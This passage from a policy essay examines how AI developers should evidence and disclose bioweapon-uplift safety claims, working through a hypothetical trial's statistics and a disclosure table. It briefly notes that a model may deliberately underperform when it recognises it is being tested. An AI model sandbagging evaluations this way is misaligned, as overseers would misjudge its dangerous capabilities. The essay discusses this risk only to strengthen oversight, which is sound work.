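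Small details of a test can change what it seems to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format it used, and the makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI published its system card, so this was not a lapse. But a reader who didn't notice the format would have underestimated the new model.

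### "No meaningful help with biological weapons"

Suppose Alder announces that outside testers found its model gives "no meaningful help" with biological weapons. Meta once made a similar claim about Llama 3.1. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the company offered only the "vague statement" that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". In this field, "uplift" means how much an AI model improves what people can do. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers who use the word mainly care whether the improvement creates or increases a risk.

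Alder's testers gave ten people the model and the internet, and another ten only the internet. Each had two days to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Anthropic reported a trial of about this size in 2025, in which groups of eight to ten people drafted plans to acquire a biological weapon. Of the seven developers surveyed in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported any such trial.

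People with Alder's model averaged 41 points out of 100, and people without it averaged 34. If the standard deviation in each group is 14 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to 20. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, and somebody at Alder shortened this to "no meaningful help". But Alder had decided beforehand that ten points would be meaningful, and the trial can't rule out a gain of ten or even 20. If the true gain is seven points, Alder would need about 170 people in each group to show that the gain is below ten.

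Under the three proposals taken together, Alder would have to disclose roughly the following.

| Evidence | Publicly | Privately, to an independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The type of attacker, the ten-point threshold, and when Alder set it | Dangerous details of the scenario |
| The testers | Who they were, who paid them, and what access they had | Any confidential terms |
| The model | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and the dates of testing | The version itself, and the full methods for getting its best performance |
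| The participants | Their number and training, and how the testers assigned them to groups | Each person's results, without names |
| Tasks and grading | The number of tasks, one redacted example, and how often graders agreed | All the tasks, answers and grading rules |
| Results | Scores with and without the model, the confidence interval, and any abandoned runs | Complete logs |
| Doubts | How the task differs from making a real weapon, and any disagreement among the testers | Ways round the safeguards that still work |

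Most of the public column follows STREAM, although STREAM's first version wasn't designed for trials with people. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) would add the model's score when it works alone. The private column lists what Vishwarupe and colleagues would send to their panel. Navaie would also require Alder to publish a log of what it withheld, signed by named people and with a date or condition for reconsidering.

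Alder has to name the exact version because testers and customers may not get the same one. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says the company gives outside evaluators "an early version" of the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, says that an early variant, with OpenAI's external filters turned off, rarely refused to help hide dangerous DNA orders from screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a variant that refused every time. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

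Dates matter because a model's behaviour can change after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to about 57% in early November. Developers can also find out later that a safeguard wasn't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and downgraded its own verdict from February. Anthropic was right to correct a claim that no longer held.

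More disclosure can't rule out that the model did worse on purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may do this if it recognises that it is in such a trial. Alder should say whether anyone checked for it.

The wording that survives depends on how much Alder can show.

- **With public evidence:** "In a trial of 20 people on a harmless stand-in task, those using the model scored 7 points higher (95% interval −6 to 20). The trial was too small to rule out a gain that we would consider meaningful."
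- **If reviewers saw the tasks and answers only in confidence:** The same two sentences, followed by "Independent reviewers examined the tasks and answers, which we cannot publish", and the reviewers' caveats.
- **With neither:** "Outside testers ran a trial that we cannot let anyone check. We do not rely on it to show that the model is safe to release."

Even with full disclosure, the trial was too small to support Alder's original sentence. With 170 people in each group and the same average scores, Alder could say that the model's help on this task was probably below the ten-point threshold. It still couldn't say that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, because that claim would need evidence about many other tasks.

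### Secrecy, cost and delay

The most serious objection is that evidence about weapons is dangerous. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they share these with an independent body, which confirms in the card what it saw. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows how much a tester can safely publish. It gives the dates of access, the score on 322 virology questions (52.0%, with a margin of 0.3 points) and a comparison with human experts. SecureBio also acknowledges that it had not systematically tried to get round the safeguards.

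Even a confidential study may carry legal risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers may risk breaking national security laws or treaties merely by studying whether AI can help with weapons. They often use harmless stand-ins instead. For example, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a description of a simulated laboratory test that used three benign organisms. Such tests are easier to publish, but the developer must then limit its claim to the stand-in or explain why the result should carry over.

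Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Navaie answers by comparing them to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug. In AI, it is less clear what can stay secret, because a good method of drawing out a model's abilities may be both commercially valuable and essential for judging a test. STREAM suggests that an outside body should check the method and vouch for it.

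Confidential review depends on finding reviewers who have no ties to the developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years. Their main text limits the panel to academics and government researchers, but an appendix also admits staff from evaluators such as METR, provided no single developer supplies most of the evaluator's funding. Excluding evaluators' staff would make the panel more independent, but it might leave too few people who understand the tests.

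The extra work looks modest. McCaslin's team found that many of STREAM's criteria can be met in a few sentences. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, shared among five to seven people, and would start with at most five papers a year. However, at a minute per prompt, one person would need 40 hours to read their 2,400 hypothetical prompts, so the panel could read only a sample. A proper trial with people would cost far more than the paperwork. Navaie worries that university groups and small companies would struggle to comply, and suggests grants and shared testing tools for them.

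Delay is a good argument against making every system card wait for peer review, but a weaker one against outside testing. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. The public summary came out on 2 December. A developer in a hurry could word its claims as cautiously as possible at release and strengthen them once outsiders had checked the evidence.

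Developers might respond to stricter rules at conferences by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the prestige of peer review, and that if a company can't satisfy even a confidential panel, readers learn something about its claim. The first part of this reply is weak because developers already announce most of their safety claims in system cards and would lose little by keeping them there.

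Navaie is more realistic about this and expects a company that adopts the code alone to fall behind competitors that don't. To prevent this, Navaie proposes that conferences, research funders, regulators and large customers require the same practices. Customers may be the most useful, because they can apply a standard to claims that never reach a conference. The official who buys software for public laboratories could refuse any model whose system card left out the information in the public column above.

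### Whom the standards would bind

None of the proposals depends on a developer's mission. Vishwarupe and colleagues base theirs on what people are likely to use a claim for, so a university team would face the same requirements as Alder or Birch. Navaie also sets requirements by a claim's consequences, with the most for claims that support a release or a government decision. The "mission" of AI safety research that the paper mentions is the field's aim of preventing catastrophes, not a company's promise. STREAM is voluntary and suits anyone who reports chemical or biological benchmarks.

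This is the right basis for a common standard, but developers that say they serve humanity could add to it. These rules mostly concern severe dangers, whereas a promise to benefit humanity also covers jobs, education and health. A developer that makes such a promise could commit to reporting its findings on those subjects just as fully, including unwelcome ones. OpenAI's economists would then have had a written rule to cite when they felt pressure to act as advocates.

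The supplement could also make vague statements more specific. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI says it treats safety "as a science", and Anthropic "as a systematic science". Each company could list the STREAM criteria it will meet and explain every exception. If a company put this list in its safety framework, California's SB 53 would require the company to follow it, although the company could still change the framework later.

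A stricter standard could reasonably also require developers to fund independent checks. Navaie suggests that funders of safety research spend 5–10% of their budgets on attempts to refute important claims. A developer that claims to serve humanity could give a similar share of its safety budget to a fund run by outsiders, who would choose which claims to test and publish the results.

Any additional requirements shouldn't make Alder run a larger trial than Birch to support the same claim. They should also be light enough that Alder doesn't drop its mission to avoid them. Birch could volunteer to meet them without claiming to serve humanity.
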